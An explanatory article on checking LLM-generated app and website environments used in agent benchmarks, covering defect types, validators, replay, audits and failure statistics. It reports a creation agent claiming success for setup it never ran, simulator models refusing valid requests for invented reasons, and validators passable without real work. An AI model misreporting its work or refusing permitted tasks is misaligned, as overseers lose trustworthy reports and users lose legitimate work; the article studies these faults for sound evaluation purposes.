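# Validating LLM-generated software environments for agent benchmarks: telling agent errors from environment defects

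## What a generated test environment is and why a failed task is ambiguous

An agent benchmark measures how well an AI agent completes tasks in software, such as topping up a wallet in a hotel app or archiving a set of emails. The agent is a language model wrapped in a program that shows the model what is on the screen and carries out the action the model chooses, repeating this until the model stops or reaches a step limit. The environment is the software the agent acts on, together with that software's data and starting state.

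A generated test environment is one whose code, data and usually tasks come from a language model. Benchmark builders used to write test environments by hand or point agents at real apps, but some now generate them. Hand-built test software has bugs too, but they are harder to ignore when no person wrote the code. When an agent fails a task, it may not have been good enough, or the environment may have had a defect, such as a broken button.

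*ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, May 2026) used coding agents (language models set up to write and edit whole programs) to produce web pages that imitate mobile apps, which other agents then had to operate. One of the pages imitates iQIYI, a Chinese video streaming service. A task in it tells the agent to buy "The Knockout Official Artbook" from the app's shop and, at checkout, to create and use a new shipping address with the recipient name "TestUser". The agent receives only screenshots and responds with taps, swipes and typed text. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, what it did and how the app responded during one attempt.

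A validator then decides whether the agent succeeded. Other sources call it a verifier, evaluator or reward function. In the artbook task, it is a few lines of generated code that search the user's orders for the book's title and check that the address on that order contains "TestUser". The validator reads the app's stored data, not the agent's report. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent: the transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

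The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. Its main parts are a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function $O$ that determines what the agent sees, and a reward function $R$. In the iQIYI imitation, the state is the stored data plus whatever page is open, the transition function is the page's JavaScript, the observation is a screenshot, and the reward is the validator's result. Any of these parts can be defective. A checkout button that does nothing is a fault in $P$, a label hidden behind a banner is a fault in $O$, and a check for the wrong name is a fault in $R$. The wording of the instruction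 and the limits on steps or time can also be at fault.

### Building the app, then the tasks

Real apps are poor places to test agents because a validator can't read most of their internal state, and nobody can rewind a payment or a live news feed. Hand-built imitations solve both problems, but each one takes a lot of work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent World Model* that τ²-bench, a well-known hand-built benchmark for customer-service agents, has three environments. Their pipeline generated 1,000 environments, for about $57 per hundred samples.

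ScaleWoB's pipeline has two stages. The first builds an app without targeting a particular task. A coding agent receives the app's name, visual style, feature summary and core interaction logic, with screenshots when they are available. It drafts a product requirements document and implements the pages, data structures and interaction logic. Then it reviews its work for gaps, updates the document, and starts another round. The iQIYI imitation took 15 rounds. In the second round, according to the agent's notes, it added missing "Collections", "About" and "Feedback" pages and made the video player handle episodes dynamically. The result of this stage is a working app with some initial mock records.

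In the second stage, the pipeline fills the app with more mock text, images and records. Another coding agent receives task specifications, which state what the user wants and how to tell whether it happened. The agent scans the code, patches the app where it lacks something a task needs, and writes a validator for each task. Liu and colleagues keep the stages separate because an app written around one task tends to support only the path that task's author had in mind. They generate several related tasks per app together for the same reason.

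Each finished app exposes three functions to the test program:

- `window.getTasks` lists the tasks, each with an identifier, a description and, where the agent must report an answer, the format of that answer.
- `window.evaluateTask` runs the validator for one task against the current state of the app and any answer the agent returned.
- `window.reset` clears the stored data and reloads the page, so that one attempt leaves nothing behind for the next.

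The released benchmark has 120 tasks in 63 apps. The tasks were developed from 260 requests by 86 people who were asked what they would like a phone agent to do. Forty-six tasks require a structured answer, such as the total a user spent on shipping, and the other 74 only require the app to end up in the right state. Tasks typically take from about 10 steps to more than 50. The same pipeline has produced a wider pool of over 100 environments and over 1,000 tasks, including desktop and in-car interfaces.

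### Code that runs and models that improvise

In ScaleWoB, the language model generates the app's code, and the app then runs as ordinary software. Another approach is to have a language model simulate the software, generating each response as the agent acts. Li and colleagues call the first approach symbolic synthesis and the second neural synthesis. *C-World* (2026) includes an example of neural synthesis, a "World Engine" that predicts what a real email or calendar service would have returned. It bases each prediction on the tool call, a description of the tool, a log of the session so far and a card of typical response patterns for that kind of tool.

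Improvising is easy to extend to new tools because nobody has to write code for them. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes improvising as scalable but prone to hallucination and to losing track of state, and code environments as deterministic but typically requiring a lot of manual engineering. Coding agents now do much of that engineering, which is a large part of the appeal of pipelines like ScaleWoB's.

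*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven improvising models keep track of state, using 400 single steps from 167 code environments. Each model got the full state before the step, the tool call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and the new state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the step changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Extended reasoning only moved that range to 19–25%. In one case, the call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four models refused them for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. One of them claimed that the sightings were duplicates within a minute of each other, when they were more than eleven days apart.

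Those percentages are somewhat harsh because the test requires an exact match, and some fields, such as clock times, are impossible to predict without running the code. The reply often looked fine when the state was wrong, which is more worrying for anyone who has to diagnose failures. On steps that changed three or more fields, 50–64% of the wrong updates from four of the models came with a reply identical to the correct one. An agent would see a normal confirmation and carry on, and a person reading the trajectory afterwards would see nothing odd.

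Generated code can be just as wrong, but its errors are repeatable. If the artbook checkout drops the new address, it does so on every run from the same starting state, so a person can replay the steps, find the faulty line and fix it. This holds only when runtime inputs, such as the clock, are also fixed. The iQIYI imitation has carousels that run on timers, so two identical sequences of taps can land on different screens. Still, finding a defect, repairing it and testing again makes much more sense when software behaves consistently, and the procedures below are mainly for such environments.

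### Pass, fail and what lies behind them

A validator marks a task as passed or failed, but either verdict is possible whether the task is sound or defective. A task is sound if its app, data, instruction, validator and resource limits are all free of defects.

| | Validator marks a pass | Validator marks a fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Task is sound** | The agent did the task | Agent error |
| **Task is defective** | False pass, unless the agent did the task properly anyway | False failure, unless the task was possible and the agent got it wrong by itself |

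An agent error is a failure that a competent agent, given the same instruction and interface, would have avoided. A false failure is a correct attempt that the validator marks as failed, or any failure on a task that nobody could have completed. A false pass is an attempt that counts as a success although the agent did not do the task properly. A score shows only whether an attempt passed or failed, so someone has to work out whether that result reflects the agent's work or a defect in the environment.

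The artbook validator shows how easily the bottom row fills up. It checks that the order's address contains "TestUser", but it does not check that the address is new. If the app lets users edit saved addresses, an agent could rename the recipient on an old one and pass. An agent that bought five other things along the way would pass as well. And had the checkout page lost the recipient's name when saving, every agent would fail, however good. (These are readings of the published code, and no one has reported an agent doing any of this.)

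How much of the "fail" column is the environment's fault depends on the agent as well as on the environment. Suppose a share $d$ of the tasks is defective, that no attempt on a defective task ever passes, and that the agent succeeds on a share $p$ of the sound ones. Then the share of failures that come from defects is

$$\frac{d}{d + (1-d)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a tenth of the tasks are defective and an agent fails all of them. If the agent passes 30% of the sound tasks, defects cause about 14% of its failures. If it passes 90%, they cause about 53%. These estimates are crude because some defects produce passes, but defects do account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. Anthropic reports from experience that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

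Its guide also gives an example, from a hand-built benchmark, of how this can affect a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks with random elements that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With fixes and a less restrictive program around the model, it scored 95%. Anthropic made both changes before reporting the new score, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from fixing the defects alone.

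Reading the trajectory helps a lot, but it does not always show whether the agent was at fault. In ScaleWoB's imitation of Gmail, one task is to find a "Client Sync" event and report its start time and participants. The instruction does not mention that the event is in the calendar, which opens from a side menu. The agent searched the emails, found nothing, scrolled for a while and failed. Liu, Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's weak exploration. That seems fair, because a person looking for an event with a start time would probably think of the calendar. But they also call the description vague, and a stricter reviewer could have sent the task back for rewording.

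A sound task needs two properties, for which the standard names are *task validity* and *outcome validity*. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the evaluation result correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. Both terms come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew up after studying 17 widely used agent benchmarks (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025).

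Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a task is impossible even for a capable agent, or when a shortcut lets an incapable agent succeed. Outcome validity fails when the validator rejects good work or accepts bad work. Zhu and colleagues illustrate both with established benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which has agents fix real software bugs, violates outcome validity because an incorrect fix can still pass the tests. In the airline part of τ-bench, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to refuse. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than one built on GPT-4o. The checklist classifies this as a task validity failure, since the agent passed without applying any ticket rules. It could equally be an outcome validity failure, since the validator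 accepted an empty response as a refusal. The boundary between the two is not sharp, but repairing the environment requires deciding whether to change the app's code or the validator's.

### ScaleWoB's review loop

Liu, Ye and colleagues write that flawed interaction logic or interface design in the generated apps may make some tasks impossible, and they put each app through review together with its tasks.

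The builders first run a validation agent on every task in the bundle to test the app, not to score the agent. The generated validator marks each attempt, and tasks that pass are provisionally accepted. For each failure, human experts review the trajectory and material from the environment to decide whether the agent or the environment is to blame, a step called triage. If they find a defect in the environment, they write targeted feedback, and the whole bundle goes back to the coding agents for repair and then through the same tests again. Bundles that pass enter a candidate pool, and reviewers check random samples from it for usability, logical consistency and whether the tasks are reasonable. Before release, people check by hand every environment and task in the benchmark, which has 63 apps and 120 tasks. For the wider pool, the paper describes only the test-and-repair loop and the random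 sampling.

In Agent World Model, which generates environments for training agents, Wang and colleagues have a language model read the trajectory and the results of code checks on the database, then return one of four labels: Completed, Partially Completed, Agent Error or Environment Error. ScaleWoB relies on experts to separate agent errors from environment errors, and they review only failures. If its validation agent passes a task without actually completing it, no expert sees the trajectory at that stage, and the mistake goes uncorrected unless the random audit or the final manual check finds it.

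## What goes wrong in generated environments, and how often

A generated app can look right on every page and still make a task impossible. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a generated shop where the task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The site had no working route to the cart. The product list priced the mouse at $24.99, but the mouse's own page priced it at $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the screen without putting anything in the stored cart. The validator required an order with the status "placed", which no button on the site could set. Every agent would fail this task, even though the shop would look ordinary in screenshots.

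### Kinds of defect

Some defects are easier to spot, such as a checkout link that returns a "page not found" error or a button that ignores clicks. The defect in the mouse shop's "Add to cart" button is harder to spot because the button appears to work. In the trajectory, the agent clicks the right button, sees the page change, and later finds an empty cart.

Data can be wrong, or missing with a placeholder in its place, such as a price field that reads "TBD". For an agent that works from screenshots, images are data too. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) compared its own imitation websites with other generated collections and found one imitation of Amazon that filled its product slots with generic scenery. An agent told to choose the red kettle there could identify it only if the caption mentioned the colour.

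Pages can also contradict each other. If a task asks for a mouse under $30, and the same mouse costs less than $30 on one page but more on another, an agent that buys it and an agent that reports no suitable mouse can each be correct according to the page it read. An environment may also lack something the task requires, such as a submit button on a form or a way to place an order in a shop, even though everything before that point works.

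Some defects lie outside the app, as when an instruction is too vague to have one right answer. In *INFINITEWEB*, a system that generates websites for training agents, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell their task-writing model to avoid tasks like "Compare products and select the best one". They prefer a request for whichever of two laptops has more RAM and costs under $1,000. Several choices are defensible in the vague task, but the validator probably accepts only one.

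Validators can be wrong even when the task is clear. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent clone real websites and a language model write tasks for them. One task asks for the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. A generated program runs the search itself, finds "Reed-Hill Apartments", and stores that name as the expected answer. The most common validator fault in these clones came from resets that refilled the database with different random data. After such a reset, the cheapest apartment may be another one, and an agent that reports it correctly fails. (A validator can also be too lenient, like the artbook check that never asks whether the address is new.)

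Finally, a limit on steps or time can be too tight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped training attempts after 15 steps. When they tested two agents on their websites, successful attempts took 10 to 11 steps on average, so a cap of 15 leaves little room for mistakes. It is hard to tell how many failures such a cap causes, because it stops an agent that is acting aimlessly at the same step as one taking a long but sensible route.

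### A census of 500 raw environments

The largest count of these defects comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues. They took 500 websites that a language model had written in one pass, with no checking or repair, and 6,842 tasks that came with them. The sites imitate shops, social media, banks, schools, healthcare providers and government offices. The census sorts defects into four classes:

- structural defects, such as broken links and unreachable pages
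- semantic defects, such as invalid values and placeholder text
- consistency defects, where pages contradict each other
- feasibility defects, where a missing control or step leaves a task with no possible path to completion.

Vague instructions and tight limits have no class of their own. Faulty validators enter only when nothing in the app can satisfy them.

To check whether a task is feasible, a program tries every action available on the page from the task's initial state, then every action from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. The task counts as feasible if any of these states satisfies its completion condition. This test is fairly weak because a task can pass even if its validator accepts the wrong outcome, and the search doesn't test whether a user could work out the path.

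The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, including 4.9 that blocked tasks. Only 48.6% of tasks were feasible, which left about seven impossible tasks among the nearly 14 on a typical site. When people attempted tasks on the raw sites, they succeeded 36.9% of the time, so some of the paths the program found were evidently too obscure or awkward for a person.

Both headline figures probably make the environments look slightly better than they are. The feasible share was 46.1% on a sample of tasks tested with a second, separately written search program, and 44.8% on a smaller sample that the researchers replayed themselves. They also checked 80 raw sites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site. That audit used more categories than the census, which may explain some of the difference.

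To compare the classes, the census measures the share of an environment's tasks that each class blocks. Take an environment with $n$ tasks, and let $b_i$ be 1 if defect class $c$ blocks task number $i$ and 0 if it does not. The share for that class is

$$B_c = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{n}$$

If a missing checkout button makes seven of a shop's 14 tasks impossible, feasibility defects affect a 0.5 share of that shop's tasks. The overall rate for a defect class is the average of its shares across all environments.

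Feasibility defects are much less common than semantic and structural ones, but they are the most likely to block a task, mostly because of where they occur. A missing "place order" button blocks every task that ends in an order, whereas a site can have a lot of placeholder text on pages like "About" that doesn't block any tasks.

The measure exaggerates the difference between feasibility defects and the other classes. A feasibility defect is defined as one that leaves no way to complete a task, so its high blocking rate is partly a result of the definition. When several classes could explain a blocked task, the census also counts only the first that applies, in the order feasibility, structure, consistency, semantics. A task with both a broken link and a missing button therefore counts only toward feasibility.

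A separate experiment avoids the second problem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reintroduced specific defects into repaired environments, trained the same small agent on each version, and measured how far its success rate fell below that of an agent trained on the repaired versions. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible completion conditions caused the largest drops. Semantic defects were the most frequent in raw sites, but many of them had little effect. An impossible task harms training because the agent receives a failure signal however well it acts. In a benchmark, every agent loses a point on an impossible task, while a badly written product description usually has no effect on scores. The total number of defects is therefore a poor measure of how trustworthy the scores are.

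### What remains after coding agents test their own work

The census is close to a worst case, because builders rarely release a first draft. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' own repair method raised the feasible share to 94.8%. Coding agents can now open the app in a browser, try it out and fix the defects they find, so the defects they miss matter more.

*WebHarbor* provides the most direct evidence. Its coding agents build an imitation of a real website around a set of target tasks, attempt those tasks in the browser, and add whatever is missing. In a pilot study of 26 websites, 13 had visual or asset defects, such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as unresponsive buttons. At least 14 of the sites, and possibly all 26, therefore had some defect. The paper reports that coding agents often overlook such problems, while human reviewers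 spot them easily. A coding agent may get the target tasks working but leave the rest of the site inaccurate or shallow.

Chae and colleagues had four graduate students check a sample of their cloned sites, which a coding agent had already tested in a browser. Navigation and forms worked every time, login 95% of the time, filters 88% and search 81%. Search is probably the hardest function to test because a user can type anything. The students judged 90% of tasks executable and 76% of validators correct. They rated only about 30 items in all, so the 76% could easily be off by 15 points either way. Even so, the validators probably need checking as well as the app. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the validation programs reliably exposed the answers that resets had made stale.

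| Environments | Checks before the count | Who or what judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' raw sites | None | Search program | 48.6% of tasks feasible |
| *WebHarbor* pilot | Coding agents attempted the target tasks | Human reviewers | 14 of 26 sites had broken or shallow interactions |
| Chae and colleagues' clones | Coding agent tested the site in a browser | Four graduate students | 90% of tasks executable, 76% of validators correct |
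| *INFINITEWEB* | Automated tests for each task | Human evaluators | 95 of 100 tasks passed |

The rows are not directly comparable. *WebHarbor* counts sites while the others mostly count tasks, and a site with one dead button may still support all its tasks. The evaluators in the last row checked both the task and its validator, which makes 95 out of 100 a good result. Still, the table suggests that self-testing removes most impossible tasks but leaves many smaller faults.

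Results on WebGen-Bench, a test of website generators, are similar. An AI agent tries to use 101 generated websites, and the test scores what it manages to do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran it on four systems, all using the same language model. Scores ranged from 84% to 96% for displaying data and from 58% to 81% for working functions. Some of the lost points may come from the testing agent's errors rather than website defects, the same ambiguity that affects the benchmarks WebGen-Bench is meant to help build.

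### Guaranteeing only what the tasks need

*INFINITEWEB* tries to guarantee only the functions that its tasks require, rather than the whole site. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's tasks and behaviour confine it to a narrow part of the site, so errors elsewhere do not affect what it learns.

The system generates eight to ten tasks per site, then works out what data and functions they need. A language model writes the code for those functions and a set of tests for it. If the product data includes items at $29.99 and $45.00, for example, a test checks that a search for products under $50 returns exactly those items. When a test fails, the model receives the expected and actual results with the relevant code and tries to fix the code. In one case, the function for requesting a product demonstration returned nothing, and the model repaired it in the next round. Most sites pass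 within three rounds, and 1.5% still fail after the maximum of eight.

These tests check the code behind the pages. The system generates the pages themselves in parallel, so a passing test does not prove that the right button calls the right function. The human check of 100 tasks is better evidence on that point.

The weak part of the argument is the phrase about the agent's own behaviour. Agents take different routes, and one that does not yet know the site will open menus that the task's author never considered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report no test of what happens in that case. The nearest evidence is the *WebHarbor* pilot, whose builders also started from target tasks and found broken or shallow interactions on more than half of the sites.

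Suppose an agent looks for a laptop through a category menu instead of the search box, and the menu leads to an empty page. It may conclude that the shop has no laptops and give up. A more persistent agent would go back and search, but with a cap of 15 steps, the detour could cause it to fail. The real website would have shown the laptops, so either failure would be weak evidence of how the agent would do there. It could still count as an agent error, because the task was possible and a competent agent might have recovered.

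Even when the alternative route works, the validator may not recognise it. *INFINITEWEB* gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints. If the task is to find and buy a product, the checkpoints might be submitting a search, viewing the product, adding it to the cart and checking out. An agent that browses to the right product and buys it has done what the user wanted, but could lose credit for never submitting a search.

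Such faults may be acceptable in training. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on 600 of these tasks improved from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld, a hand-built benchmark of desktop tasks, so training on the sites clearly helps. Faults matter more in a benchmark because each one changes a score that people will use to compare agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested two agents on their own sites and attribute the low completion rates, 7.4% and 14.1%, to difficulty. If 5% of tasks are defective, as the human check suggests, defects explain only about 6% of the stronger agent's failures, and difficulty is a good explanation. If freely exploring agents run into fatal defects on 30% of tasks, defects explain about 35% of those failures. Only a review of the failed trajectories could show which estimate is closer.

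### When a model invents each response

The defects described so far are all in generated code. When a language model instead generates the app's responses directly, it can make a new error in each one. EnvSimBench found that models rarely update the state correctly, and it also shows where the errors come from.

To build the test, Liu, Hui and colleagues let an agent use 191 code environments and recorded each tool call, its reply, and the stored data before and after the call. In the 400 steps they kept, the environment rejected 20 calls, 80 calls succeeded without changing any data, and 300 changed between one and twelve items. Every step starts from the correct state, so the test excludes errors that would build up over a whole session.

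In a larger version with 100 steps for each number of changes, the models got the new state right 53–81% of the time when one item changed, 22–39% when two changed, and 1–6% when five changed. Accuracy rose slightly at seven changes. In the original set, the large updates that models got right were mostly repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, which every model in one comparison did correctly.

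Mixed updates are much harder. One call verifies a one-time passcode and changes five fields, including the time of verification. Six of the seven models gave exactly the right reply, but none produced the right state. No model could have known the exact time, but only one got the other four fields right. Among failures with three or more changes, only 23–28% involved an unpredictable value like this, so such values can't explain most of the errors. Omissions were more common. In failed cases where a step should have created a new record, such as a log entry, the models left it out 68–79% of the time.

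The models also ignored data they had been given. In one step, the stored data showed a task as "in progress", and the call was supposed to mark it as completed. One model refused, responding that the task was already complete. Another responded that a dependency was unmet, and a third that it could not find the task.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report a much better result for improvisation, with a model that generated every response matching the reference state 97.1% of the time. This is partly because most steps in a normal session, such as opening a page or scrolling, don't change the stored data. A simulator that never updated the data still scored 71.5% on their measure. EnvSimBench deliberately takes three-quarters of its steps from those that do change it, and accepts only exact matches. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and the two studies also used different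 apps and models.

The steps that change something matter most in a benchmark, because validators usually check their results. Suppose a task needs three updates of one item each, and the model gets each right 81% of the time, the best result in the larger test. If the errors are independent, all three updates will be right in about 53% of attempts. An agent that does everything correctly could still fail almost half the time, and the error might appear somewhere else on the next attempt.

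## Validation agents and what a trial run can show

Tasks need a trial run before release, and many builders now give that job to a validation agent. How much its results prove depends mostly on whether the builders give it the solution to replay, evidence of a correct setup to audit, or only the instruction, as ScaleWoB does.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What a good result proves | What a bad result proves |
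|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a known solution | Instruction, solution steps, expected answer | Whether the steps lead to the answer | One route works | The route, the answer, the site or the replay is faulty |
| Auditing evidence of correct setup | Screenshots, logs, scripts, a checklist | A list of problems | The auditor found no fault in what it looked at | There is a specific suspected fault that someone can check |
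| Attempting the task without the answer | Instruction only | The validator's verdict and a trajectory | The validator accepted an attempt that started from the instruction alone | Very little, because the agent may be at fault |

### Replaying a known solution

In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) used language models to build a benchmark of browser tasks without human annotation. One agent plans a task, including a solution path and an expected answer, another builds a website for it, and a third repairs the site and adds pop-ups and cookie banners like those on real websites. Finally, a validation agent receives the finished site, the solution path and the answer.

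It makes three checks:

1. The reasoning in the solution path has to lead to the expected answer.
2. The steps have to work in a real browser, within 50 actions.
3. The final result has to match the expected answer exactly.

During the replay, the agent takes a screenshot and reads the page's structure, works out the next action from the solution path, and carries it out. If the same action fails three times in a row, the agent flags the task as unsolvable. The scored agents have the same 50-action limit as the replaying agent, so a successful replay shows that the known route fits within the limit, but an agent that has to find the route may need more actions.

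The real browser matters because the earlier repair agent works only on source code, so it can miss a button that exists in the code but doesn't appear on the screen.

Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed, and the other 326 had to be repaired or discarded. The pass rate varied less with difficulty than with subject. It was 71.7% for the easiest of three levels, 81.0% for the middle one and 69.8% for the hardest, but 88.9% for information retrieval and 63.9% for consumer transactions such as shopping and booking. This makes sense if replay mostly detects faults in the site, since a checkout has more stored data that can be wrong than a page of facts.

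Yuan and colleagues also tested how much the earlier stages contribute. The share of tasks that passed the replay was 51.4% without the repair agent or a second model to review the plan, 59.5% with the repair agent alone, and 74.1% with both. The first two figures come from 210 tasks each and the last from the full run of 1,260. With samples this size, the eight-point gain from the repair agent could be partly luck, but the 15-point gain from reviewing the plan is too large to be explained that way. Many faults apparently start in the plan, before the website is written. The experiment shows that better building gets more tasks through the replay, but not how many of those tasks are sound.

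One published trace shows why a replay can pass a task that would cause other agents to make errors. The task is to book a wedding venue on the only Saturday in May 2026 that falls in an affordable price tier while the white roses are in peak bloom, and the correct total is $11,440. The validation agent typed 16 May 2026 into the date field, but the form recorded 2 February of the year 516. The review page then showed a venue price of $0 and a total of $7,920. The agent compared this with the expected total, went back, and tried several date formats. The price updated when the agent clicked on another field after typing. The agent finished in 24 steps, and the task passed.

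An agent without the answer might have noticed the strange date or the free venue, but it might also have confirmed the booking and failed without warning, because the site deliberately returns a plausible confirmation code for a wrong booking. Yuan and colleagues regard the date field as a realistic obstacle, which is fair because date fields on real websites can be just as awkward. But a reviewer should still know about it, and the verdict "solvable" doesn't include that information. An agent that works around problems raises fewer false alarms than a fixed script, which would have stopped at the first wrong total, but it also leaves more minor problems unreported.

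Replay can also bypass the browser. Chae and colleagues find expected answers with validation programs that simulate each task in code. This shows that the data contain an answer, but not that the search box on the page works.

A successful replay also says nothing about whether the validator would reject bad work. *FACET*, a generator of command-line tasks, therefore adds a control. As *FACET* (2026) defines it, a task is acceptable only if all four of these conditions hold:

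- the environment builds
- the validator rejects the starting state
- the reference solution runs
- the validator accepts the state that the solution leaves behind.

Testing the starting state catches validators that would pass an agent for doing nothing. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses the same pair of tests and adds a separate agent, with read-only access, that looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

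Even with these controls, the validator has only accepted one solution, usually from the same pipeline that wrote the validator, so the two can share a mistake. *CLI-Universe* (2026) provides a rare outside check. Its pipeline wrote new tests for 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a hand-built benchmark of command-line work, and the official solutions passed on 91% of the sampled tasks. On the other 9%, either the official solution was wrong or the new tests rejected a correct one. The second explanation seems more likely for most of them, and if it is right, the tests would wrongly fail any agent that solved those tasks in the official way.

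### Auditing evidence of correct setup

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) turns 200 existing applications, from medical imaging viewers to accounting systems, into test environments. A language model writes the scripts that install the applications, load data and prepare each task. Because the applications are real, buttons that do nothing are less of a worry than in a generated app, but the setup can go wrong in many other ways.

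A creation agent writes the scripts, launches the application, looks at the screen and fixes what it can. Without outside checks, it often stops early. It may fill the application with placeholder data, leave it on a setup wizard, or report success without running the task setup. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the agent loses track of its remaining work after reading and writing hundreds of thousands of tokens. It fixes many of the omissions when told to reread the guidelines and checklists each time it stops.

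The agent's final report is a poor guide to what it did, because an agent that forgot a step may also report having done it. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore require screenshots of the running application and of each task's starting state, along with logs and records of database and file checks. If the application has crashed, a screenshot shows the crash even if the agent's report doesn't mention it.

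An audit agent then reviews this evidence. It has the same tools and files as the creation agent and can launch the environment if necessary, but it is prompted to treat the creation agent as an adversary. It must ignore code comments and prefer screenshots to written claims. Its checklist covers the clarity of the instruction, the starting state, the authenticity of the data and the quality of the evidence. The findings go back to the creation agent, and the loop repeats. Aggarwal and colleagues separate the roles because an agent that reviews its own work tends to confirm it, and because written audits give people something they can check.

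In one environment, the task was to complete a few practice trials of a psychology experiment by pressing the arrow keys. A screenshot showed that the experiment accepted only the left and right shift keys. The audit agent called the task impossible as described, and the creation agent rewrote the instruction. An unaided attempt could have left this fault undetected, because an agent that read the screen would have pressed the shift keys and passed.

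Another audit found a task that leaked its answer. The task was to count the DNS queries (requests to look up an internet address) in a file of network traffic, and the instruction's example of the answer format was "19", which was also the correct count. A trial run would have passed that task too.

Audits have the opposite weakness from replay, because their instructions accept evidence that a task looks feasible, such as a correct starting screen and sensible data, without requiring anyone to complete it. The mouse shop with no working cart would look fine in a screenshot of its starting state. Some audit findings also describe problems with the evidence rather than the environment. In a customer-management system, the screenshot labelled as a task's starting state showed a blank form. The audit agent rated this as critical, although the setup script opened the right page.

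Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a different model makes a better auditor. On ten applications, they compared self-audits, in which the model that built the environment also audited it, with cross-model audits, in which another model used the same prompt and checklist. Both kinds found all the critical issues, but the cross-model audits found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment, mostly of low to moderate severity.

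The clearest example is OpenELIS, a system for managing medical laboratories. The self-audit described the patient data as good. The other model read the script that loaded the data and found a hard-coded list of patients, despite comments in the script that the data followed World Health Organization figures. It also found a log entry showing that the setup had failed to locate a test called "Creatinine", which might make one of the tasks partly impossible.

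This comparison supports auditing with a different model, but it doesn't measure the benefit of separating the roles, because the self-audits already had a separate auditor with an adversarial prompt and only the model changed. "All the critical issues" can only mean those that at least one audit found, and some of the extra findings could be false alarms. In the main pipeline, versions of Claude Opus filled both roles, so a different auditor model would probably have found a little more.

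The full loop is too expensive to run on every task. An agent writes about five tasks per application and tests them in the running software, and a cheaper model then writes about 75 more from those examples. A vision model checks these additional tasks only by comparing the first screen with the instruction. In a test on ten applications, 88.9% of tasks written from examples passed this check, against 55.2% of those written without examples. The check removes many broken setups, but it can't detect problems that occur after the first click.

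### Attempting the task without the answer

A single run tests more of the environment when the agent gets only the instruction. To pass, the agent has to understand the wording, find a route through the interface and leave the app in a state that the validator accepts. A pass is therefore better evidence that the environment works than a successful replay is, unless the validator is too lenient. A failure may only mean that the agent wasn't good enough.

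Repeating the attempt helps, and Bayes' rule gives a first estimate of how much. As in the earlier formula for a single failure, $d$ is the share of defective tasks, $p$ is the agent's success rate on sound tasks, and no attempt on a defective task ever passes. A defective task therefore fails $k$ times in a row with certainty. A sound task does so with probability $(1-p)^k$ if the attempts are independent and every sound task is equally hard. The share of all tasks that fail $k$ times is $d + (1-d)(1-p)^k$, and the chance that one of them is defective is

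$$P(\text{defective} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{d}{d + (1-d)(1-p)^k}$$

| Defective tasks ($d$) | Agent's success on sound tasks ($p$) | Chance of a defect after one failure | After five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 29% | 76% |
| 20% | 80% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 51.4% | 40% | 64% | 93% |
| 9.3% | 40% | 15% | 57% |

A stronger agent needs fewer failed attempts to give the same evidence of a defect. After two failures by the agent that passes 80% of sound tasks, the chance of a defect is 86%, which is higher than after five failures by the agent that passes 40%.

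The last two values of $d$ come from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' study of generated websites, in which 51.4% of tasks were infeasible before repair and 9.3% after three rounds. In a first draft, five failures are strong evidence of a defect, but after those repairs they make one only slightly more likely than not. As repairs continue, builders who still treat repeated failure as proof of a defect will spend more and more of their time repairing things that work.

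In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this test to generated command-line tasks. They kept only the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which eliminated about half of the candidates. If o3 had even a 40% chance of solving each sound task on a single attempt, practically all of the discarded tasks would be defective. That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that sound tasks are equally hard.

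### Why hard tasks look defective

The tasks that Gandhi and colleagues kept contradict this assumption. About half of them passed on all 16 attempts, which would almost never happen if each attempt had a 40% chance. A given agent consistently finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, so after the first few failures, builders learn little from further attempts.

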